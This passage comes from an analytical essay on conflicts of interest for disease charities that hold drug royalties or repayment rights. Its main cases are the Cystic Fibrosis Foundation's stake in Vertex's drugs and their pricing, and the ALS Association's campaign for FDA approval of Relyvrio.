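The answer depends heavily on whose costs the charity counts. If it counts everyone's, *h* is close to 1, and at a 10 percent royalty its spending has to be ten times as valuable as leaving the money with the people who paid. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation could cite Vertex's drugs as evidence that its spending is that valuable, but one exceptional success is a poor guide to what its next dollar will achieve. If the charity counts only its own patients' costs, and they pay 5 percent of the price, *v* has to exceed only 0.5, which almost any competent research programme would achieve.

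The condition compares a higher price with a lower one and ignores other ways of raising the money. A 10 percent royalty is an expensive way to fund research, because payers spend $10 for every $1 that reaches the charity. After the price cut in the example, payers could give the charity the $15,000 it had lost and still be $135,000 better off. In practice nobody makes that transfer, so the charity would lose the money. But the good it does with the money is a weak defence of the price, because most of what payers spend goes elsewhere.

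### A charity that wants nothing for itself

A charity can have this conflict of interest without being greedy. Suppose it pays its staff modest, fixed salaries and spends every dollar of royalties on research for its patients. Halving the price would still cut its research funding by $15,000 for each patient treated. The charity has a reason to prefer the higher price because it cares about its mission, and the more it believes in its research, the stronger that reason seems.

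The problem is that the charity itself estimates *v*, which measures its own work. Suppose *r* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.5, so a higher price does net good only if *v* exceeds 5. If the charity believes *v* is 6, it will think each extra dollar charged does a little net good. If *v* is really 3, each extra dollar does 0.3 of good and 0.5 of harm. An honest charity that overrates its programmes can therefore end up defending a price that hurts the people it serves.

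A defender could reply that a royalty gives a charity a conflict of obligation, not a conflict of interest. The National Academies chapter separates the two, describing a conflict of obligation as one in which two legitimate duties collide and neither obviously comes first. One of its examples is a doctor who must keep a patient's infection confidential and also protect the people that patient might infect. A disease charity arguably has a duty to help current patients afford their drugs and a duty to find better drugs for future patients.

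This argument has some merit, since any disease charity has to divide its efforts between present and future patients. But a charity that lives on donations can campaign for a lower drug price without reducing its research budget, provided its donors do not object. If the charity earns a royalty on the drug, a lower price cuts that budget. The royalty income is a secondary interest, even when the charity spends it well, because it matters only for what it can buy.

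### What the evidence on patient groups shows

The claim that financial interests sway judgment is the hardest to test for royalties. An Institute of Medicine committee found no systematic research on institutional conflicts of interest. It did cite social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence individuals' decisions and that people may not notice the influence. The nearest evidence for charities comes from patient groups that accept donations from drug companies.

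Such donations are common. McCoy, Carniol and colleagues (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations*, examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 large US patient groups with annual incomes of at least $7.5 million. At least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and only one group stated that it did not. At least 39 percent had a current or former industry executive on the board. Only 12 percent had published a policy on institutional conflicts.

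The sums were harder to establish. Of the 59 groups that disclosed the size of donations, 23 received at least $1 million a year from industry, and 11 got at least a tenth of their income from it. The study relied on voluntary disclosure, so it probably undercounts the money, and it left out smaller groups. It measured how common the ties were but did not examine whether they changed what the groups did.

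A systematic review by Fabbri and her co-authors found 26 studies of industry funding, but only four examined its relationship to what the groups said or published.

| Issue | Groups with industry money | Groups without |
|---|---|---|
| European proposal to give companies a larger role in informing patients | 6 of 6 in favour | 0 of 5 in favour |
| US guideline to reduce harm from opioids | 4 of 9 in favour | 15 of 17 in favour |
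| US proposal to reduce Medicare's spending on certain drugs | 110 of the 147 groups opposed had industry money | No comparison |
| Harms of breast screening listed on websites | 3.7 of 17 on average | 10 of 17 on average |

The European result is striking for such a small sample. If funding were unrelated to the groups' positions, a split this complete would occur about once in 460 times. But the same study found little difference between funded and unfunded groups on two related questions, broadcast advertising and naming brands in disease-awareness campaigns. In the opioid study, the funded groups had taken money from opioid manufacturers in particular, which makes that comparison more informative. The difference on breast screening could be due to chance, since only 16 groups took part.

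The Medicare figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. About 75 percent of the groups that opposed the proposal had industry money, but so did 83 percent of the large groups that McCoy and colleagues studied. The samples differ, but these figures give no reason to think that opponents took industry money more often than patient groups in general.

A report by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for lower drug prices, has the same problem. In *Patient Groups, Big Pharma & Medicare Price Negotiation*, Knievel and Claypool (2026) checked 74 organisations that had signed a letter supporting the EPIC Act, a bill that would delay Medicare's negotiated prices for many drugs by four years. At least 54 of the 74 (73 percent) had financial or partnership ties to drug companies. Knievel and Claypool did not check groups that stayed out of the campaign, so the report cannot show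 whether money made a group more likely to sign.

Fabbri and colleagues rated the certainty of the comparative evidence as very low and pointed out that companies might choose to fund groups that already agree with them. *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* gives some support for this, noting that companies disproportionately fund groups concerned with the diseases their drugs treat. If so, funded groups could be more likely to agree with companies even if funding changed no group's position. Funding could still change the public debate by giving sympathetic groups more money to make themselves heard.

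Asking the groups directly does not settle the matter either. In a survey reported by MDedge, a medical news service, about two-thirds of patient groups took money from for-profit companies, but only 22 leaders, or 8 percent, said they felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. Leaders may not want to admit to pressure, and a survey cannot detect influence they have not noticed.

The newest study, Kanter and Mankowitz's *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026), examined 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022 at which experts advised the FDA on drugs. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative had an active role in an advocacy group that took drug company money that year. At 11 percent, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these representatives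 voted differently from others, so it shows how often the risk arises but not what effect it has.

Together, the studies make it likely that funded groups side with their sponsors more often than unfunded groups on at least some issues, but they do not show that the money is the reason.

### Why gifts and royalties may act differently

A company that donates to a charity can stop if the charity criticises it. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* notes that a patient group may find it difficult to criticise a company and keep a productive relationship with it. A royalty is a contractual right, so the company has to pay it whatever the charity says in public. The charity loses royalty income only if its criticism reduces the revenue on which the royalty is paid.

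Suppose one charity receives a gift of $1 million a year from a drug's maker, and there is an even chance that the company will end the gift if the charity attacks the price. The expected loss from speaking out is $500,000 a year. Another charity holds the 10 percent royalty from the earlier example, with 1,000 patients on the drug, and has a 2 percent chance of getting the price halved. Halving the price would reduce its royalty by $15 million a year, so its expected loss is $300,000 a year. The royalty is 30 times the size of the gift, but the gift is the stronger reason to keep quiet. If the second charity had a 20 percent chance of success, its expected loss would rise to $3 million a year. A royalty therefore gives a charity more reason to keep quiet when its criticism is more likely to lower the price.

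A charity that holds a royalty may depend on the company in other ways. If the two are still developing drugs together, the company can withhold cooperation, and the charity then faces the same pressure as a group that relies on gifts.

Companies choose the groups they donate to, so a group may already agree with a company before it receives any money. With a royalty, the charity chooses the company and pays it, often years before there is a drug or a price to have an opinion about. If the charity later changed its position on prices, it would be harder to attribute the change to the company having picked a friendly group.

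Few studies examine stakes rather than gifts. *Corporate practices and health* describes research by David Stuckler and colleagues, which found that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's endowment was heavily invested in food and drug companies, including McDonald's and Coca-Cola. The article says this deserves attention because the foundation gives low priority to non-communicable diseases, to which processed food and sugary drinks contribute. But the foundation might have set the same priorities with a different portfolio, and the article includes no comparison that would test this.

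## The price of cystic fibrosis drugs and what the foundation said about it

Vertex launched Kalydeco, a drug that patients would take for the rest of their lives, in the United States in early 2012 at $294,000 a year. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation sold most of its stake in Vertex's drugs in 2014 and the rest in 2020, so readers can compare its statements about their prices with what it stood to lose at the time.

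### The doctors' protest

In July 2012, 28 doctors and scientists wrote to Vertex that it was charging an "unconscionable" price for a drug that patients, families and doctors had helped fund through $75 million in donations. One of them, Paul Quinton, has cystic fibrosis and discovered the basic defect that causes it. He told WNYC's *Too Ornery to Die* (2016) that the protest put him in a difficult position, because he had friends who would "shake hands with the devil" for a cure.

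The letter achieved little. *$300,000 a year?* (2013), an article on Boston.com, reports that its co-author Brian O'Sullivan, a professor of pediatrics at the University of Massachusetts, had a cordial meeting with Vertex's chief executive, and that Vertex then raised the price by about $13,000. Vertex said the price reflected how well the drug worked, its development cost and the company's plans to reinvest in drugs for more patients. It also said most patients paid only $15 to $50 because insurance covered the rest.

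O'Sullivan and two colleagues made a broader argument in the Journal of the American Medical Association in October 2013. As researchers divide diseases into smaller genetic groups, each new drug has fewer buyers and a higher price, and O'Sullivan did not think the health system could sustain that. He also objected that public funders and charities had paid for much of the science behind these drugs, according to UMass Medical School (2013).

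The doctors had aimed their protest at Vertex. The reporter John Fauber turned attention to the foundation in a May 2013 article in the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel. A blog post, *Is the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation a Charity or a Venture Capital Firm?* (2013), reproduces long passages of it. The foundation's chief executive, Robert Beall, told Fauber that it had not asked Vertex for a more affordable price. "That would have been a deal-breaker," he said. He also said that no patient or insurer had raised a conflict of interest with him.

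Fauber also looked at new treatment guidelines that strongly recommended Kalydeco. The foundation had paid for the guidelines and employed three of their ten authors, and four others worked at institutions that received its grants. Eric Campbell, a Harvard researcher who studies conflicts of interest in guidelines, saw no difference between this and guidelines funded by drug companies. The recommendation was easy to defend, because no other drug treated the cause of the disease and, in a 48-week trial, lung function rose by about 10 percent on Kalydeco and did not improve on a placebo. Independent authors would probably have given the same advice, but doctors could not be sure of that.

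According to Knight Science Journalism, an MIT site that reviews science reporting, Fauber found that the foundation had by then already sold future royalties for $150 million and immediately given half the money back to Vertex for more research. The sale must have covered only part of the foundation's rights, because the foundation still had $3.3 billion worth to sell the following year.

### Quinton, Emanuel and Beall in 2014

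After the foundation announced the $3.3 billion sale in November 2014, critics focused on the charity. Quinton told the New York Times, in remarks that Common Dreams reprinted, that he wanted the foundation to "do more to get the price of this drug down" and was somewhat concerned about "the possible appearance of a conflict".

In *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*, a report by the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, University of Pennsylvania ethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued that the windfall came from the drug's very high price, and that many families with the disease bore that price, including some who had donated to the foundation. He was less sure what the foundation owed them, and called the question "uncharted territory".

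Emanuel was right that the price and the payout were linked. But the drugs would have been valuable even at a much lower price. If Vertex had charged a third as much and sold to the same number of patients, the royalties might have fetched about $1.1 billion, about seven times the $150 million the foundation invested.

Beall replied in several interviews. The day after the sale, he said on The Diane Rehm Show, a US radio programme, that the foundation did not set the price and was "not at the table". He also said that the price was too high and that he worried whether the country could keep paying for such drugs. The foundation seems to have had no say in the price, but Beall had told Fauber that it never asked for one, so its exclusion was partly its own choice.

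He told WHYY that "no one's profiting here", because the foundation would put the money back into work for patients. He said the only conflict of interest would be to stop making such investments. He was answering a charge of greed but not Quinton's concern, because a charity can have a conflict of interest without keeping any of the money for itself.

Beall also told Rehm that the foundation would reduce or give up its royalties if that brought the price down to something reasonable, but it had sold nearly all of them the day before. Giving them up would have made little difference anyway, as Beall acknowledged when he called them a very small percentage. Kalydeco's price was by then $311,000. If the foundation had given up its whole ten percent royalty and Vertex had passed on every dollar, the drug would still have cost about $280,000.

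Rehm asked whether the foundation would use the windfall to help patients pay. Beall said the money would disappear very quickly, and the arithmetic supports him. Kalydeco for the roughly 1,150 eligible Americans cost about $360 million a year at list price. Vertex's next drug, Orkambi, could treat up to 8,500 more people at over $250,000 a year each, or more than $2.1 billion a year in total. Paying for both drugs would have used up the $3.3 billion in about 16 months. Quinton, however, had asked the foundation to press for a lower price, which would have cost it very little after the sale.

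### Statements made while the foundation still had a stake

The table lists the foundation's statements on price alongside its financial interest at the time, including the $5.8 billion clause that remained in effect after the 2014 sale.

| Date | What the foundation stood to gain from Vertex's sales | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | A royalty on the cystic fibrosis drugs | It had not asked for a lower price, because that would have ended the deal |
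| November 2014 | A share of royalties above $5.8 billion a year, then a remote prospect | The price was too high |
| June 2018 | The same share; the drugs had sold about $2.2 billion in 2017 | The method behind a report calling for large price cuts was flawed |
| April to August 2020 | The same share, now close to paying out | The same objections to a second report |
| December 2022 | Nothing beyond a possible $75 million from the final sale | Vertex should reverse a cut in its help with patients' bills |
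| October 2023 | The same | A state board's method was flawed; no view on the price itself |

The two reports came from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a nonprofit that judges whether US drug prices match the drugs' benefits. ICER estimates how much a drug improves health, and then the highest price at which paying for it does more good than harm. The harm falls mostly on other people, because an expensive drug raises insurance premiums and copays, which leads some of them to delay care or drop their insurance.

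In its first review of Vertex's drugs, ICER (2018) found that Kalydeco, Orkambi and Symdeko all worked but would need discounts of up to 77 percent. It also recommended that patient groups that fund research should demand price commitments from the companies they help. A foundation representative said at ICER's public meeting that Vertex had not included the foundation in pricing discussions.

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2018) welcomed the discussion but had "serious reservations" about ICER's model. It said the model relied too much on a measure of how much air a patient can force out in one second, missed the gains from starting treatment early, and captured only a fraction of the effect on patients' schooling and work. Mary Dwight, its head of policy, said the foundation often heard from people worried about affording the drugs, but the foundation did not call for a lower price.

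Two years later ICER reviewed Trikafta and gave it the highest rating for clinical benefit. According to ICER (2020), a fair price would be $67,900 to $85,500 a year, at least 73 percent below the list price. That April the foundation repeated its objections, called for a balance between rewarding innovation and preserving access, and urged insurers not to rely on ICER's analysis alone (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, *CF Foundation’s Statement on ICER’s Revised Evidence Report*, 2020). At ICER's public meeting in August, the foundation's vice president of clinical research argued that Trikafta had been on sale for less than a year, too short a time to measure its long-term benefit (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, *CF Foundation Leaders Provide Expertise During ICER Public Meeting*, 2020).

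These were serious objections, and later evidence partly supports them. The foundation's patient registry shows that deaths among patients aged 12 and over with the most common mutation fell from 13.6 to 6.0 per 1,000 a year after Trikafta's approval. But if the fair price rises in proportion to the benefit, Trikafta would have to do nearly four times as much good as ICER estimated to be worth what Vertex charged, because a 73 percent cut leaves only 27 percent of the price.

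The foundation's financial interest in Vertex's prices was also growing quickly at the time. Analysts expected the drugs' yearly sales to peak at $8.8 billion. The foundation's remaining right would have been worthless if sales had stayed below $5.8 billion for good, about a third less than that forecast, and ICER was recommending a price cut more than twice as deep for Vertex's best-selling drug. The foundation sold the right in November 2020, three months after the meeting. It did not mention the right in any of these three published responses to ICER. In its 2014 announcement, *CF Foundation Announces Unprecedented Acceleration and Expansion*, it had at least told readers that it might receive more money if Vertex's therapies did well.

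### Statements made after the final sale

In October 2022 Vertex told patients that it would change its copay assistance, which helps them pay the part of the bill their insurer leaves to them. Some insurers run "accumulator" programmes, which don't count the company's payments towards the patient's yearly deductible or spending limit. Once the assistance runs out, the patient still owes the whole deductible.

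In December the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation publicly urged Vertex to reverse the decision immediately, and called the burden on patients "onerous, arbitrary, and unfair". It had already written to Vertex's executives and met them several times. It also organised a protest letter from 206 directors of cystic fibrosis care centres, who warned that some patients might stop or reduce their doses. The foundation's comments on the list price had never been so harsh.

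The foundation would probably have objected even if it had still had royalties to protect, because the change took money directly from its patients. Royalties would also have given it a financial reason to want the company to keep helping patients pay, since patients who give up a drug generate no royalties.

The foundation's next statement on price is better evidence about its motives because it came three years after the foundation's last sale. In 2023, Colorado's Prescription Drug Affordability Board reviewed whether Trikafta was affordable. *CF Foundation Provides Comments to Colorado's Prescription Drug Affordability Board* (2023) objected to the board's plan to treat Vertex's older drugs as alternatives. The foundation said that about 230 people in Colorado had mutations that only Trikafta could treat, and that Trikafta worked much better than Orkambi or Symdeko. It also argued that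 the review came too early and supplied summaries of about twenty studies showing Trikafta's benefits. It gave no view on whether the price was fair. The foundation had responded to ICER's review of Vertex's prices in much the same way.

The foundation's current policy takes the same approach. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Prescription Drug Affordability for People With Cystic Fibrosis* supports caps on copays, bans on accumulator programmes and rules that would stop insurers from labelling covered drugs as non-essential. All of these reduce what patients pay without lowering what Vertex charges. A ban on accumulators would help Vertex, because its assistance to patients would count towards the limit after which insurers pay everything. The foundation says it is also engaged in Medicare's price negotiations and with state affordability boards. The closest it comes to a position on price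 is a principle it presented at a meeting with the US administration, that drugs should cost no more than a level which "does not prohibit access for patients".

If the royalty had been the main reason for the foundation's restraint, its position on the list price should have hardened after 2020, but it barely changed. Only Beall's remarks in 2014 fit that explanation. He called the price too high as soon as the foundation had sold its main stake, and according to Truthout he also called Orkambi "too expensive". But he was answering interviewers who had just learned of a $3.3 billion payment. He also left the following year, and his successors may simply have been more cautious. Two decades of partnership with Vertex may still have shaped the foundation's outlook in a way that outlasted the money, and comparing dates cannot rule that out.

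### Other reasons for restraint

The foundation may have feared that patients would lose coverage if it fought over price. Some payers had already restricted Vertex's drugs. Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, limited prescriptions of Kalydeco through 2014 and cited the cost, and nine of Canada's ten provinces delayed covering it, according to a *Letter to shareholders* (2015) from Vertex investors. Four Arkansas patients sued the state and became gravely ill while they waited, according to Patients For Affordable Drugs, a US campaign group. If the foundation had called the drugs overpriced, it might have given other payers an excuse to restrict them too.

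ICER's leaders rejected this fear in *An Open Letter to the CF Community*, writing that they knew of no insurer that had considered refusing to cover the drugs after the 2018 report. New York's Medicaid programme had used that report to set a target price for Orkambi and had promised not to make the drug harder to get. The letter is good evidence that ICER's reports did not lead insurers to refuse coverage outright, but weaker evidence about the paperwork and delays that insurers can impose. ICER itself asked insurers to remove "superfluous requirements" for coverage. But Arkansas restricted Kalydeco because of its price without any campaign by the foundation, so the foundation's silence did not protect those patients, while a lower price might have.

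A charity that wanted Vertex's trials to continue also had good reason to fear antagonising the company, because in 2018 the best hope for most patients was a drug still in those trials. Yasinski's *Vertex and Treating CF* reported that after France demanded a large discount on Orkambi in 2018, Vertex withdrew planned French trial sites for one of its new triple combinations. It later opened French sites for another. New York asked the makers of 30 drugs for discounts that year, and every company except Vertex made an offer.

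Most American patients did not pay the list price. One of them, Sean O'Malley, told WHYY that his drug cost him $15 a month, and Vertex gave it free to uninsured people who earned less than $150,000 a year. A charity for people with cystic fibrosis could reasonably care more about what patients paid than about the $311,000 list price, whether or not it held a royalty. But patients do pay some of the wider cost of their care, which weakens this defence. In a 2024 study that the foundation cites, more than a third of people with the disease had delayed or gone without some care because of cost.

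Some campaigners attacked Vertex directly. Patients For Affordable Drugs (2018) launched a petition for lower prices, and a campaigner named Keeping, who had raised $90,000 for cystic fibrosis research and also owned Vertex shares, said the company had "betrayed the worldwide cystic fibrosis community". Keeping's shares would have lost value if the campaign had succeeded, so a financial interest does not always stop people from criticizing a company. But the campaign group exists to lower drug prices, so its example does not show what a disease charity without royalties would have done.

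### Britain's Cystic Fibrosis Trust

The Cystic Fibrosis Trust, Britain's main charity for the disease, is a closer match. It is unclear whether the Trust held any stake in cystic fibrosis drugs. In campaign material, the Cystic Fibrosis Trust (2020) wrote that only donations made its work possible, so any royalty income was probably small or nonexistent. A charity could honestly write that while holding rights that had not yet paid out, so the Trust probably held no stake, but this is unproven.

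Britain's dispute was over Orkambi, which had a list price of about £100,000 a year. In 2016 NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which drugs are worth their cost, declined to recommend it. Vertex and the health service were then deadlocked for more than three years. Vertex offered a package that included its future drugs and called it "the best offer in the world". The health service asked Vertex to waive confidentiality so that the public could judge the offer. In March 2019 a patient nominated by the Trust was one of the witnesses who gave evidence to the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee, according to the committee's *Availability of Orkambi on the NHS* (2019). That month the Trust also responded publicly to news that Vertex had thrown away thousands of packets of expired Orkambi.

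Vertex and NHS England agreed a deal in late 2019. Patient groups had kept up pressure on both, according to Scrip's *Vertex Versus NHS England*, and in 2018 some had urged the health service to accept Vertex's offer. British campaigners were more vocal than the American foundation, but they were demanding access to the drug, and many would have accepted a high price if the health service had paid it.

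The British comparison cannot isolate the effect of the royalty, because the two charities faced different problems. English patients could not get Orkambi through the health service, while most eligible Americans could get it through their insurers. A royalty also would not have given the Trust a reason to stay quiet, because a drug that the health service refuses to buy earns no royalty. An American charity with no royalty on a $300,000 drug for its disease would be a better comparison.

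### Whether the foundation could have bargained for a lower price

Peter Kolchinsky, the biotechnology investor who defended the royalty sale, wrote that the foundation "could not possibly have any leverage" over Vertex's price. Some strong evidence supports him. Only two companies had returned Beall's calls when he sought a partner, and Beall thought asking about price would have ended the deal. Once Kalydeco was on sale, it had no competitor, so nobody could credibly threaten to stop prescribing it. Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York had more leverage over the price of Zaltrap, a colon cancer drug, because doctors could use other drugs instead. The hospital refused to offer Zaltrap at $11,000 a month in 2012, and the maker later halved the price.

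The foundation was in a much better position to negotiate on price in 2000. Beall told Rehm that Aurora did not have the resources even to start the work, and the contract gave the foundation the prospect of a licence to the drugs. A funder that can take a drug to another company can ask for terms on its price. By 2004, eight years before there was a price to dispute, the foundation had given up that prospect in return for a share of the income.

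The royalty gives a rough idea of how large a price cut the foundation could have won, because it shows what Vertex was willing to concede. A royalty of about 10 percent costs a company roughly as much as a 10 percent price cut, so if the foundation had taken its whole return as a lower price, Kalydeco might have launched at about $265,000 instead of $294,000. The foundation may not have got the best deal available, but even a better negotiator would have been unlikely to win anything near the 73 to 77 percent cut that ICER later recommended. A company also has to pay for its own late-stage trials, and a strict price limit could have led Vertex to abandon a programme it had only inherited.

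The foundation could more easily have won smaller concessions, such as a place in discussions about price or a limit on yearly increases. Vertex had raised Kalydeco's price by about 6 percent within three years of its launch. By the end of 2023 Trikafta's list price had passed $326,000, and doctors protested again, according to The Boston Globe's *Doctors protest cost of Vertex cystic fibrosis drug* (2024). Shareholders had a formal way to raise concerns about pricing, which the foundation lacked because a royalty carries no such right. In 2015 a group of shareholders proposed that Vertex report on the risks its pricing created, and US regulators rejected Vertex's argument that it already did so.

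The foundation's trial network and patient registry gave it another source of leverage after 2012, since Vertex needed both for its next drugs. But to use it, the foundation would have had to threaten to delay treatments for the 96 percent of patients whom Kalydeco did not help, and Vertex would have had little reason to believe the threat.

Other funders have obtained terms on access. When the Gates Foundation gives grants to companies or invests in them, it requires them to commit to making the resulting products available at affordable prices to poor people in developing countries. It attached this condition to its $52 million investment in the German biotechnology company CureVac in 2015. A company that needs early money will evidently accept limits on its prices, so asking for them does not always end a deal. But the limits apply mainly to countries where the company would have sold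 little at full price. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's patients lived in the United States, where Vertex expected to make most of its profit.

Yale University's experience with the HIV drug stavudine has the same limitation. Yale held the patent, had licensed it exclusively to Bristol-Myers Squibb and earned tens of millions of dollars a year in royalties. In early 2001 Médecins Sans Frontières asked Yale to allow cheap generic versions into South Africa. Yale at first replied that the licence left the decision to the company. Students and researchers campaigned, and William Prusoff, one of the scientists behind the drug, supported them publicly. In March the company announced it would not enforce the patent in South Africa and cut its own price there.

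Neither Yale's stake nor its lack of contractual control over prices prevented the concession. The university's royalties came overwhelmingly from rich countries, so the concession cost it almost nothing. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation could have sought a similar promise for patients in poor countries, where Vertex had few sales to lose. A comparable cut in the American price would have threatened most of Vertex's revenue from the drug and most of the foundation's royalty.

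## Charities that asked regulators to approve drugs they had funded

A charity with a stake in an experimental drug usually earns money from it only if regulators approve it. This gives the charity a reason to lobby for approval and to keep quiet about price. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's lobbying raised few doubts, because Vertex's drugs did well in trials and the FDA had little reason to refuse them. The conflict matters more when the evidence for a drug is weak. The best-documented example is the ALS Association's campaign for Relyvrio, which the FDA approved in 2022 but which later failed in a larger trial.

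### The ALS Association's stake in Relyvrio

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and most patients die within two to five years of diagnosis. In the summer of 2014, people around the world poured ice water over their heads to draw attention to the disease. According to Inside Philanthropy's *A Period of Rapid Change* (2022), this "Ice Bucket Challenge" raised $115 million in six weeks for the ALS Association, a US charity that funds research and campaigns for patients.

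The association spent a little of that money on AMX0035, a combination of two existing compounds that was later sold as Relyvrio. Amylyx, a small company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the drug. In July 2016 the association and another charity announced a joint grant of $2.96 million for its first trial in ALS patients (ALS Finding a Cure (2016)). The association's own contribution was $750,000 for Amylyx's research and $1.4 million for the group of clinics that supported the trial.

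In return, the ALS Association could recoup up to 150 percent of what it called its research investment. If the clause covered the whole contribution, which the association rounded to $2.2 million, it could receive at most $3.3 million, or $1.1 million more than it had spent. If the clause covered only the $750,000 that went to Amylyx, the maximum was about $1.1 million, a gain of $375,000. Even the larger repayment would have equaled less than 3 percent of the $122.5 million in research spending that the association lists in *ALS Ice Bucket Challenge Commitments*.

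### The campaign for approval

The CENTAUR trial enrolled 137 people for 24 weeks and gave about two-thirds of them the drug and the rest a placebo. Patients on the drug lost physical function about 25 percent more slowly, a difference of roughly two points on the scale doctors use to score abilities such as walking, speaking and breathing. Everyone could then take the drug in an extension study, and those who had taken it from the start of the trial lived about six and a half months longer.

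FDA reviewers doubted the survival result. One of them, Tristan Massie, told the agency's outside advisers in March 2022 that the researchers had not planned to measure survival alone in the extension, that few people had expected the drug to prolong life, and that the statistical evidence was borderline. The trial's critics also pointed to high dropout rates and to an early problem with the placebo supply, which had prevented the first 27 patients from being randomly assigned.

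Calaneet Balas, the association's chief executive, urged the advisers to recommend approval. According to the transcript published by the FDA (2022), she disclosed the $2.2 million, the 150 percent cap and the association's plan to spend any repayment on research. She said "we would be here today for any potential ALS therapy" that was safe and offered clinical benefit. She called the drug "both safe and effective" and said the worst outcome would be to reject it.

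The panel voted 6–4 against the drug. The ALS Association pointed out that the vote did not bind the FDA and asked the agency to approve the drug anyway. It asked again after Canada approved the drug, citing several dozen ALS specialists who also wanted FDA approval. The Scientist's *Independent FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approving ALS Drug* describes an aggressive lobbying campaign by patients and their families.

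In September 2022 the FDA took the unusual step of calling the panel back. Amylyx presented new analyses, including one that estimated a survival gain of about ten months. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen objected that the company had mostly reanalysed data from the same trial, which could not confirm its own result. Justin Klee, Amylyx's co-chief executive, made a new promise to withdraw the drug if PHOENIX, a trial of 600 people, failed. Scott Kauffman, who chaired the association's board and whose son has ALS, praised this as "creative problem solving" (FDA, 2022, transcript of the second hearing).

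This time the panel voted 7–2 in favour, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *In reversal, FDA panel recommends controversial ALS drug*. The FDA approved Relyvrio that month but acknowledged a "degree of residual uncertainty", in the words of a headline listed in Pink Sheet's *ALS Drugs*. Amylyx set a list price of about $158,000 a year.

The PHOENIX trial found no difference between Relyvrio and a placebo, and Amylyx withdrew the drug in April 2024. In an update to *Our Position on Supporting Approval of Experimental Therapies*, the association said it stood by its campaign. It argued that a mistaken approval would at worst have given people a harmless drug that did not work, while a mistaken delay would have denied them a life-prolonging drug for two years. The update did not mention the repayment, so it is unclear whether Amylyx ever paid the association anything.

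The association's comparison leaves out some of the harms of a mistaken approval. Insurers and patients paid for a drug that did nothing. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a group that scrutinises medical products, also warned the panel that approval would undermine trials of other ALS drugs, because patients would be less willing to risk receiving a placebo. She doubted that Amylyx would keep its promise to withdraw the drug, since companies rarely do so voluntarily, but Amylyx did withdraw it.

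### Whether the stake explains the campaign

The association held a stake and lobbied for approval, but the stake explains the lobbying only if the association would have acted differently without it. The two hearings allow a rough comparison between speakers with and without financial ties to the company, because the FDA invites public speakers to declare such ties.

| Speaker | Declared tie to Amylyx | Position |
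|---|---|---|
| ALS Association | Grant repayable at up to 150 percent | Approve |
| Les Turner ALS Foundation | Donations; all drug companies together supplied under 2 percent of its revenue | Approve |
| Muscular Dystrophy Association | None | No view on the drug; asked the panel to be flexible about evidence |
| Several patients and relatives | None | Approve |
| Public Citizen | None | Reject |
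| National Center for Health Research | None | Wait for more evidence |

Others with nothing to gain financially pressed at least as hard as the association did. Steve Kowalski, who had ALS and represented no organisation, told the panel that the disease felt like being buried alive. Katrina Byrd asked for approval even though her partner had died more than two years before the hearing, 76 days after being diagnosed. The Les Turner ALS Foundation, which declared small donations but no right to repayment, said there was "no other moral choice".

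The speakers divided mainly by whom they represented. Groups representing ALS patients wanted the drug approved, while watchdogs representing the public or consumers in general did not. *Access to Medicines, Access to Markets* notes that groups formed around life-threatening diseases are very likely to seek early approval. A dying patient has good reason to accept a drug on weaker evidence than a healthy taxpayer would. The association exists to serve such patients, which is enough to explain its position.

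Patient groups have also campaigned for drugs in which they had no known stake. MDedge's *Do Neurology Patient Advocacy Groups Wield Too Much Power?* describes a 2016 hearing on eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Fifty-two speakers, most of them from patient groups, pleaded for approval. The panel voted no. Sarepta, the company behind the drug, mobilised families to press the FDA, which eventually approved it. Sarepta has a history of giving money to patient groups, so not all of these campaigners were independent of the company, but donations do not depend on approval as payments under a repayment clause do.

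The Alzheimer's Association campaigned for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 against its panel's advice. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare* (Greenberg, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the association's 2020 letter to the agency did not disclose at least $1.4 million it had received from the drug's makers, Biogen and Eisai, since the 2018 financial year. But Greenberg and colleagues found no sign that the association organised a mass campaign, although it had the means to do so, when Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, later asked for public comments on whether to pay for such drugs. Medicare's decision mattered greatly to Biogen, so if the company's money had driven the association's earlier support, one would expect the association to have pushed just as hard at that stage.

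Testimony at FDA panel meetings also suggests that financial ties explain only a small part of the support for new drugs. Leah Rand and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, analysed 1,481 testimonies from 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. PharmaVoice reports that 82 percent supported the drug, and that speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest were 11 percent more likely to do so. Those figures imply support of about 87 percent among speakers who disclosed a conflict and 78 percent among everyone else.

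Other researchers have found a stronger link. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, gives odds ratios of 3.0 to 6.1 for favourable testimony by speakers with financial conflicts. These ratios would raise support from 78 percent to between 91 and 96 percent. Most speakers with no declared conflict still wanted approval. The conflicts in these studies range from consulting fees to travel expenses, so the figures are weak evidence about stakes in particular.

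The ALS comparison also has weaknesses. Many of the untied patients had taken Relyvrio in the trial and believed it had kept them alive, which made them unusually committed. The association may also have influenced people who had no stake, since it ran a public meeting called "We Can't Wait" in 2021 and sent the panel comments from patients and families. If an organisation with a stake helps shape what patients think of a drug, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the stake made no difference.

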